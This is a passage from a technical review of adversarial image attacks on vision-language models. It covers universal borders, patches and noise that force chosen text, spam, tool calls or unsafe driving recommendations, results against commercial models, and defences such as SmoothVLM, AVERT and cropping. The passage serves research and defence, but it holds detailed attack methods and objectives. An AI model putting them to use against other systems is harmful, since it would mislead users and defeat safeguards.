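| Semantic Router corner patches, 40 pixels | 7.1% | four corners | LLaVA-1.5 | different chosen text per class | 81.8% on average |
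| Seven squares (Parekh) | 1.2% | squares with most attention | BLIP | chosen word in the caption | 94–96% |
| Video patch, 96 pixels (Tang and colleagues) | unknown | one corner | Qwen3-VL | overlong answer | 2 → 173 tokens |
| Robot patch (Lu, Yu and colleagues) | 5.0% | places without objects | OpenVLA | failed task | success 76.5% → 0.5% |
| HardPatch, image-specific (Ai and colleagues) | up to 8.2% | most influential cells | BLIP-2 | chosen text | similarity 0.43 → 0.84 |

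Only neighbouring rows from the same experiment can safely be compared directly. These are the two borders on ResNet-50, the two patches on CLIP, and the border and corner patches within AnyDoor and within Semantic Router. Of these, only AnyDoor and Semantic Router compare a border with patches. The LaVAN row can be loosely compared with the border over the edge, because both attacks alter about 2% of an ImageNet photograph, but their goals differ.

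Neither Parekh, Tang and colleagues nor Lu, Yu and colleagues tested a border. Ai and colleagues compared HardPatch with AnyDoor on LLaVA-1.5 and reported similarities to the target text of 0.87 and 0.81, respectively. This is weak evidence about borders, because the comparison is between a universal attack and an image-specific one, and it imposes a limit of 8 per pixel, which AnyDoor's border doesn't have.

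## Whether the semantic content survives

Researchers who say that an attack preserves a picture's content often cite an image-quality score as evidence. Such a score measures how much the picture has changed, not whether a person can still tell what it shows.

### What image-quality scores measure

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change over all pixel values. With values between 0 and 1, the score in decibels (dB) is

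PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 1 / MSE )

and a higher score means a smaller change. Suppose that an attacker covers the edge of a 224-pixel image with a border 4 pixels wide. The border takes up 3,520 of the 50,176 pixels, or 7.0%. If the mean squared change inside the border is 0.1, meaning that a typical value moves by about a third of the full range, the MSE for the whole image is 0.0070. The table compares this border with three other changes.

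| Change to a 224-pixel image | Pixels altered (%) | MSE | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border over the edge, 4 pixels wide | 7.0 | 0.0070 | 21.5 |
| Square of 59 pixels in the centre, same mean squared change | 6.9 | 0.0069 | 21.6 |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 100 | 0.0010 | 30.1 |
| Every value changed by 16/255 | 100 | 0.0039 | 24.0 |

The border has a much worse PSNR than the noise, though it leaves 93% of the pixels unchanged. It scores the same as a square that might cover the only object in the photograph. The equation in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) shows that, for a given image, PSNR depends only on the total squared change, regardless of where the change occurs.

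SSIM (structural similarity) slides a small window over both pictures, compares them at each position and averages the results. For a clean window a and an attacked window b, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, the score is

SSIM = [ (2·μ_a·μ_b + c₁) · (2·σ_ab + c₂) ] / [ (μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁) · (σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂) ]

The constants c₁ and c₂ are small (0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1). Identical windows score 1. According to *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021), the measure is based on the idea that human vision is very sensitive to structure.

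SSIM penalizes the border less than PSNR does. The usual 11-pixel window doesn't touch the border at 93% of its positions, so the average stays at about 0.93 even if every other window scores zero. The same calculation gives 0.90 for the square in the centre, so SSIM barely differs between hiding the edge and hiding the subject.

For faint noise, the score depends on the picture underneath. If the noise randomly raises or lowers every value by 8/255, the score is about 0.48 in a perfectly flat window and 0.98 in a strongly textured one (standard deviation 0.14). This roughly matches what people see, since noise is easier to spot on a clear sky than on grass.

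LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the resulting features. A distance of 0 means no difference, and *AFLOW* (2023) describes the measure as calibrated to human perception. However, the network is itself vulnerable to adversarial changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023) gives examples of images with small adversarial changes that get large LPIPS values. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) found that imperceptible changes could reverse the judgement of every similarity measure it tested. LPIPS may therefore overstate how different an attacked image looks to a person.

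*Anti-I2V* (2026), which adds protective noise to photographs, argues that PSNR and SSIM also penalise colour changes that people hardly notice. The paper's argument also defends its own method, which had the lowest SSIM in its comparison (0.80).

### What people notice and what they still recognise

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports the largest relevant human study. Each of 330 people recruited online saw 50 bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, some clean and some with noise computed separately for each image. Most people spotted the noise at ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, and over 80% did at ε = 8. The universal full-image perturbations in earlier sections mostly use ε = 10 to 16.

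These participants had seen examples and knew what to look for. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 people a looser question, whether a single image looked "natural and realistic". They said yes for 77.3% of images with noise at ε = 16 but only 19.0% of images with a visible adversarial patch. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning tried to pick the attacked image from a pair. They succeeded 94.5% of the time with an ordinary patch and 4.2% of the time with one optimised to be hard to see.

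All three studies tested whether people notice a change, but a person who notices a patch can still name the dog beside it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested recognition itself and found that small perturbations can mislead people who have little time to look. The same perturbations generally don't change what people see when they have unlimited time.

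Attacks on adversarially trained models can be an exception. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, because people misread them too. The estimate comes from a small-scale human study of images only 32 pixels wide. They also cite earlier work in which people were easier to fool when the attacked network had first been made robust. Perturbations made on robust encoders such as FARE, which transferred best in the tests of Mei and colleagues, might owe part of their strength to changes that alter the picture for people as well, though this is only a guess.

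No published study appears to have tested people on images with adversarial borders. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) describes visible perturbations, including borders, as conspicuous but usually ignorable, but does not measure whether people ignore them. The argument that the content survives a border therefore relies on the picture inside it being unchanged.

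That argument fails when something important is at the edge. A 4-pixel border on a 224-pixel image hides 1.8% of the width on each side, as does a 6-pixel border on LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel canvas. On a square screenshot 1,000 pixels across, that is an 18-pixel strip, about the height of a line of small text. It could hide a page number, a timestamp, a subtitle or the first letters of every line. In a car's camera frame, a pedestrian walking into view appears at the edge first. Shrinking the picture to make room for the border avoids the loss but makes small text slightly smaller. The attacks described earlier used borders on photographs, generated images and video frames, which lose less to a border than documents do.

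### Disturbing an answer and inserting a chosen one

For the model, the content survives if its answers still reflect the picture. A single success rate usually can't show this, because it may count any changed answer or only answers that contain the attacker's text. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, scored the two outcomes separately on the same answers. Their attack combines two existing methods:

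1. Choose a phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". Optimise one abstract image for 2,000 steps so that a group of two to four open VLMs responds to it with the phrase. Each step uses one of 60 ordinary questions, picked at random.
2. Pass this image through a CLIP encoder and a pretrained decoder, which turn it into faint noise with ε = 16.
3. Add the noise to a photograph or screenshot and compare the model's answers about the clean and noisy versions.

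The noise depends only on the abstract image, so each combination of phrase and model group has one universal perturbation, which covers the full image. Liu and Lao used seven phrases and three model groups to make 21 perturbations, and added each one to seven pictures. They asked each model 15 questions per picture, which produced 6,615 pairs of answers. The attacked images had a PSNR of about 25.2 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 14/255 per pixel value.

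A program first compared the wording of the two answers and counted an answer as disturbed if their similarity was below 0.85. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then rated the answer's change from the clean one as none, slight, substantial or complete. It also rated how much of the attacker's content appeared. "Weak" meant a fragment of the theme, "partial" meant a related expression such as "account number" for "card number", and "confirmed" meant the phrase itself or something very close to it.

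| Model | Pairs | Wording disturbed (%) | Substantial or complete change (%) | Any trace of the target (%) | Phrase itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 2,205 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.907 | 0.091 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 735 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 0.952 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL, 1.3 billion | 1,470 | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.565 | 0 |
| BLIP-2, 2.7 billion | 2,205 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4 | 46.6 | 0.756 | 0.030 |

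One could thus report a success rate of 66.4% or 0.03% from the same experiment. Liu and Lao stress that the attack disturbed the wording roughly 90 times as often as it produced any trace of the target. In one place they attribute the 90-fold gap to the 46.6% figure instead, which would make the gap about 62-fold.

Neither end of the range measures how much content survived. Changed wording is a weak sign of lost content, because a model that picks a different word early in a long answer may phrase everything after it differently. The experiment also has no random-noise control, and noise of the same strength might push many answers below the 0.85 threshold too. The judge's first rating is more useful, since "slight" means the answer drifts but still addresses the same core question. Excluding BLIP-2, about 30% of the answers changed slightly or not at all, so the attack usually, but not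 always, damaged the model's account of the picture.

BLIP-2's apparent immunity is doubtful. Liu and Lao suggest that its Q-Former, a component that compresses the image into 32 vectors, may filter out the noise. But an appendix mentions that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and attacked images. Because these answers never described the image, they can't show whether the noise changed what the model recognized in it.

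This also undermines Liu and Lao's claim that additional surrogates raised the share of disturbed answers, which was 50.0% for groups of two models, 66.2% for three and 74.7% for four. BLIP-2 was in every group and supplied a half, a third and a quarter of the answers, respectively. Since nearly all the other models' answers were disturbed, BLIP-2's shrinking share accounts for the whole rise.

The attacker's phrase appeared in full only twice, both times on a screenshot of program code, when the user asked Qwen2.5-VL to extract all the text. The answer for the clean image listed the code's imports, while the answer for the attacked image described browser tabs and gave the web address. On a shipping bill, DeepSeek-VL output a made-up account number and bank details after an attack with the phrase "tell me your card number". Liu and Lao conclude that insertions occur mostly on pictures suited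 to transcription. This fits the strongest cases but not the full set of 50 traces of a target, because the four text-heavy pictures had 29 and the three photographs had 21, about seven per picture in both groups.

Liu and Lao checked the judge against Claude Opus 4.7, another language model, which they call a human labeller. The two models agreed substantially about inserted content (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77), but this does not replace a check by people. In one manual test, GPT-4o described the attacked code screenshot as distorted but still transcribed the imports correctly. Liu and Lao kept no transcript of this test.

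The low insertion rate reflects this pipeline more than universal perturbations in general. The decoder in the second step was not trained on the attacker's phrase, and Liu and Lao themselves blame the decoder for losing specific words. AnyDoor and Semantic Router, which trained their borders directly through the target model, made LLaVA-1.5 write the exact target in about 90% of the easier tests.

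### Hiding one object and keeping the rest

Some attacks are designed to preserve most of the content for the model. They are intended to protect privacy by preventing a VLM from recognizing one object in a photograph, while a person can still view the whole image. These attacks are image-specific, and the user draws a box around the object.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, change the pixels so that the encoder's tokens attend little to the tokens inside the box and the value vectors of those tokens shrink. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by asking "Is there any [label] in the image?" All the models had detected the object before the attack. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5 detected it in 1.7% of the photographs, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%.

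To measure what remained, they computed the cosine similarity between sentence vectors of the captions for the clean and attacked images. With SBERT, a common sentence encoder, the average was 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 for the other two models. These scores are hard to interpret. The boxes covered 62% to 63% of the image on average, so a caption that omits the object but is otherwise correct should differ a lot from the clean one. A wrong caption can also score well. In one variant, LLaVA-1.5 replaced hidden objects with related ones, such as a sea anemone for a lionfish, and the similarity rose to 0.73. The scores cover only images on which the hiding worked.

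The main tests set no limit on the change per pixel. With ε = 20, detection was still 30.8% on BLIP-2 and 39.6% on InstructBLIP, so hiding the object reliably required stronger changes. Without a limit, SSIM was between 0.77 and 0.89, and the changes were easiest to see in flat areas. In the examples shown, the object remains recognisable but is often visibly altered.

Hiding an object can also make a model invent another. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) attributes this to a gap in the encoder's features, which the language model fills with a plausible guess. The paper's method, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), instead makes the object's tokens resemble the background. It matches their mean and spread to those of the background tokens, pulls each one towards a weighted mixture of background tokens, and penalises any change to the background tokens themselves. Each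 pixel can change by up to 0.2 (51/255), far above the limit for most universal noise.

Guesmi and Shafique extract the objects named in the captions before and after the attack, O and O′, and define three main measures:

- **Preservation** is the share of objects in O that are still in O′.
- **Hallucination** is the share of objects in O′ that are new and that a separate object detector can't find in the image.
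- **Semantic drift** is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two captions' vectors.

The table shows their results on InstructBLIP. Masking, the occlusion control, covers the object. "Hidden" is the share of cases in which the object disappeared from the caption.

| Images | Method | Hidden | Preservation | Hallucination | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Masking | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
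| ImageNet | VIP | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | BCR | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| COCO | Masking | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| COCO | VIP | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| COCO | BCR | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Masking does the most damage to the rest of the caption, even though it changes nothing outside the box. Covering an object can alone make a model's description of everything else unreliable, which is another reason to include occlusion controls when testing patches.

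BCR's advantage is large, but the hallucination figures are suspect. Preservation and hallucination add up to exactly 1.00 in 23 of the 24 results for attacked images, including all six above. The definitions don't require this, because the two shares have different denominators and a new object that the detector finds counts towards neither. Guesmi and Shafique may have computed one measure from the other, in which case the two are not independent results.

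The preservation formula also counts the hidden object, although it is described as a measure of non-target content. BCR hid the object in 95% of ImageNet cases on BLIP-2 and still scored 0.83 for preservation. The formula allows this only if the clean captions typically named about six or more objects, so the actual calculation may have left the target out.

Guesmi and Shafique's comparison of image quality puts VIP at a disadvantage. They give VIP an SSIM of 0.804 on BLIP-2, the score Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reported under a limit of 0.2. Without a limit, VIP scored 0.893, still below BCR's 0.95.

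Even with BCR, the model's description isn't always accurate. In one underwater scene, the model replaced the hidden object with a sea urchin, which suited the coral reef but wasn't in the image. Guesmi and Shafique also warn that repeated yes/no questions about the hidden region may still reveal information about the object.

### Which designs preserve content, and for whom

How much of the image people can still make out depends mainly on the perturbation's position and strength. The attacker's training objective mainly determines the effect on the model, so a perturbation in the image's border can ruin the model's output or leave most of its ordinary answers usable.

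| Design | Content for people | Content in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted full-image noise (ETU, VEV-UAP) | probably recognisable, but many people would notice noise this strong if told to look | largely lost on the surrogate's encoder |
| Border around a shrunken or enlarged picture (Żołna and colleagues) | whole scene visible | lost, since the classifier gives almost every image the same label |
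| Border over the edge, with a trigger word (AnyDoor) | everything but the outer strip | partly kept in ordinary answers, replaced when the trigger appears |
| Border over the edge, with a target per class (Semantic Router) | everything but the outer strip | wrong answers, though the features still separate the trained classes |
| Patch away from the subject (Zheng and colleagues; Lu, Yu and colleagues) | everything outside the patch | lost for matching captions or carrying out the robot's task |
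| Changes that hide one object (VIP, BCR) | probably the whole picture, with visible changes in flat areas | one object lost, part of the rest kept |

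## Unseen models, image processing and defences

AnyDoor and Semantic Router both train their borders with the target model's weights, and Li and colleagues found that their borders did not work on other models. Attackers do not have the weights of commercial VLMs. Researchers have had more success against such models with full-image perturbations.

### A pattern trained only on CLIP

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, trained a universal targeted perturbation called UnivIntruder on a single public CLIP model. The attacker needs the name of a target class, the names of other classes that the victim model might predict, and a public set of labelled photographs, which can come from a different collection than the victim's training data.

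As before, f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. Let t_x be the name of what photograph x shows, and let R be a random transformation. The method compares two kinds of movement in CLIP's vector space:

D = f( R(x + d) ) − f(x)

A_t = g(t) − g(t_x)

D is the way the pattern moves the image's vector, and A_t is the way a caption's vector moves when the class name changes from the true one to t. For the target t* and the other class names tⱼ, training minimises

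L = −log [ exp(cos(D, A_t*)) / ( exp(cos(D, A_t*)) + Σⱼ exp(cos(D, A_tⱼ)) ) ], subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss falls when the image's vector moves in the same direction as a caption's vector does when the caption is changed to the target class, and away from the directions for the other classes. Subtracting the clean vectors removes whatever the training photographs have in common, such as a slight blue tint, so training doesn't adjust the pattern to compensate for it. R rotates the attacked image by up to 5 degrees, shifts and rescales it by up to 5%, flips it half the time, and blanks out three random rectangles.

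Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that received the target label at ε = 32 on the 0–255 scale. The classifiers were not used in training.

| Version | ResNet classifiers | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.6 | 63.5 |
| Plain vectors instead of directions | 66.8 | 48.7 |
| No other class names | 20.4 | 13.6 |
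| No random transformations | 2.4 | 6.5 |

The random transformations matter most, but they don't suit a thin border, which has to stay at the edge of the image. A 5% shift on a 224-pixel image is 11 pixels, enough to push a 6-pixel border off the canvas on one side. An attacker could still vary the surrogate model or the colours, but may find it harder to make a thin border transfer.

### What commercial models answered

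For the commercial models, Xu and colleagues lowered ε to 16 and chose "hen" as the target. They uploaded ImageNet photographs with the pattern added and asked each model to classify the picture concisely. The table shows the answers as percentages.

| Answer names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52 | 34 | 16 |
| The hen and the true object | 28 | 30 | 38 |
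| Both, with the hen as an unnatural transparent layer | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Something else | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the true object | 16 | 20 | 18 |

They count the first two rows as successes, which gives 80%, 64% and 54%. Four older transfer attacks reached 1% to 11% on the same models. These were mostly designed to transfer between classifiers trained on the same data, so the gap is partly due to testing them on a task they weren't built for.

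In the same table, the true object still appears in 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, 60% of GPT-4's and 80% of GPT-4o's. On GPT-4o, the pattern usually added a hen to the description without removing what was there. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a product search to return hens, but one who wants to conceal the object has succeeded on only a fifth of the images.

The test is small, with one target and one prompt. All fifteen figures are even numbers, which suggests 50 images per model rather than the 100 that Xu and colleagues mention. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

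Xu and colleagues also asked ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness to name what attacked images showed. Recognition stayed high at every strength from ε = 8 to ε = 32, dropping by less than 10%. At ε = 16, the volunteers judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of the samples. Asking people to name what an image shows tests whether they can still recognise its content more directly than asking them to spot a change, but ten specialists do not represent ordinary viewers well.

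Promptfoo's *Universal MLLM Target Matching*, an entry in the testing-tool maker's security catalogue, describes TarVRoM-Attack, a later method from a 2026 preprint that uses a target image instead of a target word. The attacker optimises one pattern on about 20 source photographs, using several open encoders as surrogates, so that models describe any photograph carrying it as if it were the target image. The loss moves visual tokens that already resemble part of the target towards it and keeps the rest near their original values, which stops the optimisation from drifting. Training on many targets beforehand provides a starting pattern that adapts quickly to a new target.

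The catalogue entry for the preprint lists GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main test models. The additional models include GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The entry gives no budget or success rates, and the catalogue records no independent reproduction. Like UnivIntruder, the attack adds its pattern to the whole image.

### Patches on roadside adverts

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) measured how well adversarial patches transfer between three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they put square patches on a bus shelter beside a pedestrian crossing and wider ones on a motorway billboard. The crossing patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crosses, and the motorway patch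 was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

The attacker can query a model but can't see its gradients. The algorithm tries about 6,000 random variations of the patch and moves it towards the ones that produce answers closest to the target sentence, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. It also slightly varies the patch's position, brightness and contrast so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact view.

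The next table shows the percentage of video frames in which the model recommended the target action. The number before each slash is for the crossing, and the number after it is for the motorway.

| Patch optimised on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 62.1 / 65.4 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2 | 84.4 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 74.3 | 71.7 / 73.9 |

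The headline transfer figure of 73% to 91% is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the model that the attacker optimised against. The success rates themselves are 58% to 74%. Two of the ratios also use the wrong denominator. By the paper's own formula, LeapVAD's patch transfers to OmniDrive at slightly over 100%, because it works slightly better there than on LeapVAD.

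Patches transferred better between OmniDrive and LeapVAD than between Dolphins and LeapVAD, in both directions and in both scenes. These success rates don't support the explanation given by Fernandez and colleagues, who attribute the transfer mainly to shared vision encoders and group Dolphins with LeapVAD for that reason.

The result tables also don't show how often the models recommended the unsafe action beside an ordinary advert or on drives without a patch, although the protocol includes such drives. Without these controls, it is hard to interpret the success rate of 58% to 84%, which is surprising for so small a patch. The patch fills 5% to 7% of the frame's width at the decisive moment, so a roughly square one covers less than 1% of the frame. If a model shrinks the frame to 224 pixels across, the patch is 11 to 16 pixels wide, about the size of one visual token.

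A fourth patch, optimised on all three models together, succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of cases. The paper calls it universal, but it was tested on those same three models. Combining the predictions of several models lowered attack success by 8 to 15 percentage points.

These patches exist only in simulation. Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also added their borders only digitally. A physical border would face two difficulties that a patch on a billboard doesn't. A sticker on the lens would be far out of focus when the camera looks at a distant scene, so its fine pattern would blur into a shadow. A printed frame around an object in the scene would be sharp, but it would move, shrink and tilt in the picture as the camera moved, so it wouldn't stay at the edge of the input. A thin strip held some way in front of the lens might avoid both problems if the camera has enough depth of field.

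### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

Defences can act on the image, the encoder or the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied the encoder first. FARE, which Mei and colleagues used as a surrogate, is a robust version of CLIP's encoder. It keeps its vectors close to CLIP's so that it can replace the original encoder in a finished VLM, but Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits how robust it can become.

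They instead took encoders adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web, and trained LLaVA's projection and language model with them from the start. The table shows average CIDEr scores on two caption sets and average accuracy on four question sets. "Attacked" scores are those under the strongest attack they used, with ε = 8.

| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
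|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The gain is large, but the model still loses more than half its caption score under attack. The method also lowers performance on clean images, including at reading text. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks questions about writing in photographs, was 42.9% with CLIP's encoder, 39.0% with the web-scale one and 31.0% with FARE. The method also requires retraining everything after the encoder, so developers can't quickly add it to a deployed model.

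Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. In a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, it lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the scores on attacked images at zero.

In these tests the attacker knows the defence, since the attack computes gradients through the defended model. The perturbations are also image-specific, so a universal full-image pattern with ε = 8 or less should do no more damage to these models than the table shows, provided the attack was close to optimal. But most universal patterns exceed that limit, and borders have no such limit. Croce and Hein's thin borders did heavy damage to adversarially trained classifiers, so a robust encoder would probably give a VLM only partial protection against borders.

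### Adding random noise before the model sees the image

Malik and colleagues also tested adding Gaussian or uniform noise to every image at inference, a defence for an ordinary LLaVA that takes much less computation. Under attack, the noise raised scores from near zero to about the level of the robustly trained models, and clean scores hardly changed.

They explain it by how stable the encoder's features are. Moderate noise barely moves the features of a clean image, but it moves those of an attacked image much more and tends to push them back towards the clean ones. The average cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features rose from 0.53 without noise to 0.71 with it.

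They then tested an attacker who knows about the noise and averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image (expectation over transformation) to find a perturbation that works on average. The defence still helped, but Malik and colleagues say the benefit doesn't extend to a fully white-box attacker who adapts to it. They present the defence as a practical measure against attackers who don't know how the image will be processed.

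Xu and colleagues trained the UnivIntruder pattern under random transformations so that it would withstand such processing. They tried to detect it by transforming each image in six ways, including JPEG compression and blurring, and checking whether its CLIP vector moved more than a clean image's. The scores for clean and attacked images overlapped too much to separate them. There is no reason to expect a pattern trained this way to have the unstable features that noise repairs.

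Borders also seem to withstand noise better than faint perturbations, since AnyDoor's border still succeeded on 46% to 86% of triggered questions after Gaussian noise was added. A border can change a pixel by most of its full range, so moderate noise is small relative to that change. JPEG compression halved VEV-UAP's success on LLaVA-1.5, but it may harm a border less for the same reason.

### Voting over randomly masked copies

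Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, designed a defence for patches. They noticed that an adversarial patch usually stops working when a fraction of its pixels turn black. Their defence, SmoothVLM, doesn't need to know where the patch is:

1. Make N copies of the image and black out a random share of the pixels in each.
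2. Run the VLM on every copy.
3. Have a language model judge whether each answer carries out the attack.
4. Take the majority verdict and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

If α is the chance that masking defeats the attack in a single copy, the chance that the vote defeats it is

P = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

for even N. With N = 10, this gives 99% for α = 0.8, 83% for α = 0.6 and 37% for α = 0.4. The vote therefore amplifies a defence that already works more often than not, and makes a weaker one worse.

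Sun and colleagues tested the defence SmoothVLM on 300 attacked images that made LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4 write harmful content. It lowered the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5%, and the answers recovered the original content in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. Processing ten copies of an image took under a minute, including the time for the judge, a language model with 30 billion parameters. This is faster than making one attack, which takes half an hour, but slow for a chatbot.

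The judge is a weak point because, in the formal definition, it decides whether an answer means the same as the attacker's target, which a real defender doesn't know. A general check for harmful content could replace it when the target is harmful, but it would miss Semantic Router's border, which makes the model call a picture a "crayfish".

Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence by optimising patches through the random masking itself. The training loss stayed above the level needed for success, and the resulting attacks almost always failed. They argue that forcing a whole sequence of words is already so hard that random masking makes it intractable. The attacks may also have failed because the optimiser was too weak or needed to run longer. Sun and colleagues say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to full-image perturbations, because they found adaptive attacks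 of that kind extremely hard to counter.

The first half of the argument also applies to a border. A 6-pixel border on LLaVA-1.5's canvas has 7,920 pixels. If the defence blacks out 10% of the image at random, it hits about 792 of them, rarely more than 55 above or below that. The border therefore loses nearly the same number of pixels in every copy, and the vote helps only if losing a tenth of its pixels usually disables the border. A test would have to measure how often that loss disables it.

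### Removing unusual directions from the image's values

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) works inside the language model, starting from the value vectors that text tokens read when they attend to the image. An attack that adds the same vector to all those values affects every word of the answer, whichever parts of the image the tokens attend to.

They measured this shared vector on attacked images whose clean originals they had. Removing it stopped 90% of one kind of attack and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%. The vector resembles the large shift that Li and colleagues found behind Semantic Router's border, although that shift was shared across different images and this vector is shared across the tokens of a single image.

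A defender doesn't have the clean original, so AVERT compares each input with averages from 273 clean images. It works as follows:

1. Let the model answer normally.
2. In each attention head, find the directions in which this input differs most from clean images.
3. Remove those directions from the visual tokens' values and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.
4. Replace the user's question with unrelated ones, such as a simple sum, and measure whether the answer stays probable.
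5. If the answer fails either test, generate a new one with the directions removed. Otherwise, return the original answer.

The two tests protect clean images, because the unusual directions also carry useful detail, such as small text, and removing them from every image would make the model worse. Nguyen and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 5% of answers on clean images are regenerated.

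The tests covered four VLMs and attacks that force the model to write a chosen text, add spam or issue an unrequested tool call. The comparison includes DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with an image generator, and GTM, which masks the 5% of visual tokens that most influence the output. The ranges cover the four models, and the running time is for Qwen2-VL.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Benchmark performance kept (%) | User's question answered on attacked images (%) | Running time |
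|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1–90.1 | 100 | 0.2–1.8 | 1.00 |
| DiffPure | 0 | 67.5–89.3 | 69.2–82.9 | 6.84 |
| GTM | 0.1–1.8 | 80.3–95.4 | 58.5–70.3 | 1.19 |
| AVERT | 0.1–0.6 | 96.2–98.5 | 59.5–70.4 | 2.13 |

AVERT keeps the most performance on clean images, at about twice the running time. The fourth column shows that stopping an attack doesn't restore all the content. On roughly a third of the attacked images, the model no longer wrote the attacker's text but still didn't answer the user properly. For example, it described a dog that wasn't in the picture. DiffPure did better here because it often restores something close to the clean image. Against UnivIntruder on ImageNet, however, it cut the share of images with the target label from 79.1% to 18.7%, but the classifier's accuracy on those images rose only from 5.8% to 27.4%.

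Nguyen and colleagues also attacked AVERT with full knowledge of it, on Qwen2-VL at ε = 16. One version trained the image so that the text it forces the model to produce would survive AVERT's removal step. When each image had to work for many questions, this attack succeeded 84.4% of the time without the defence and 25.8% with it. When each image was made for one question, the rates were 75.0% and 22.9%. AVERT therefore let through about three in ten of the attacks that worked without it.

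A second version of the attack was also trained to make the answer pass both tests. It never succeeded with images meant for many questions. Of the 48 images made for a single question, eight succeeded without AVERT and seven with it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that avoiding the tests made the attack much weaker, but AVERT did little to stop the attacks that still worked. An attacker allowed to change each pixel more might lose less strength.

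AVERT handled both the full-image changes and the square patches it was tested on. A border with AnyDoor's objective would meet only one of AVERT's two tests for an attack. The forced sentence appears only when the question contains the trigger, so it should be improbable under AVERT's unrelated questions, just like an honest answer. Detection would then depend on whether the sentence's probability collapses when AVERT removes the unusual directions. AVERT also needs access to the model's internal values, which usually only the model's operator has.

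### Cropping or repainting the margin

Unlike a patch or faint noise, a border is in a known place, so a defender can remove the attack entirely by cropping the outer pixels before the encoder runs. This requires no detector or access to the model. Deleting the outer visual tokens after the encoder has run would be too late, because attention has already spread the border's effect to the other tokens.

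The defender has to guess the width. The table gives the area lost on LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel canvas.

| Margin cropped on each side (pixels) | Picture left (pixels across) | Area lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 324 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 320 | 9.3 |
| 14, one ring of visual tokens | 308 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 296 | 22.4 |

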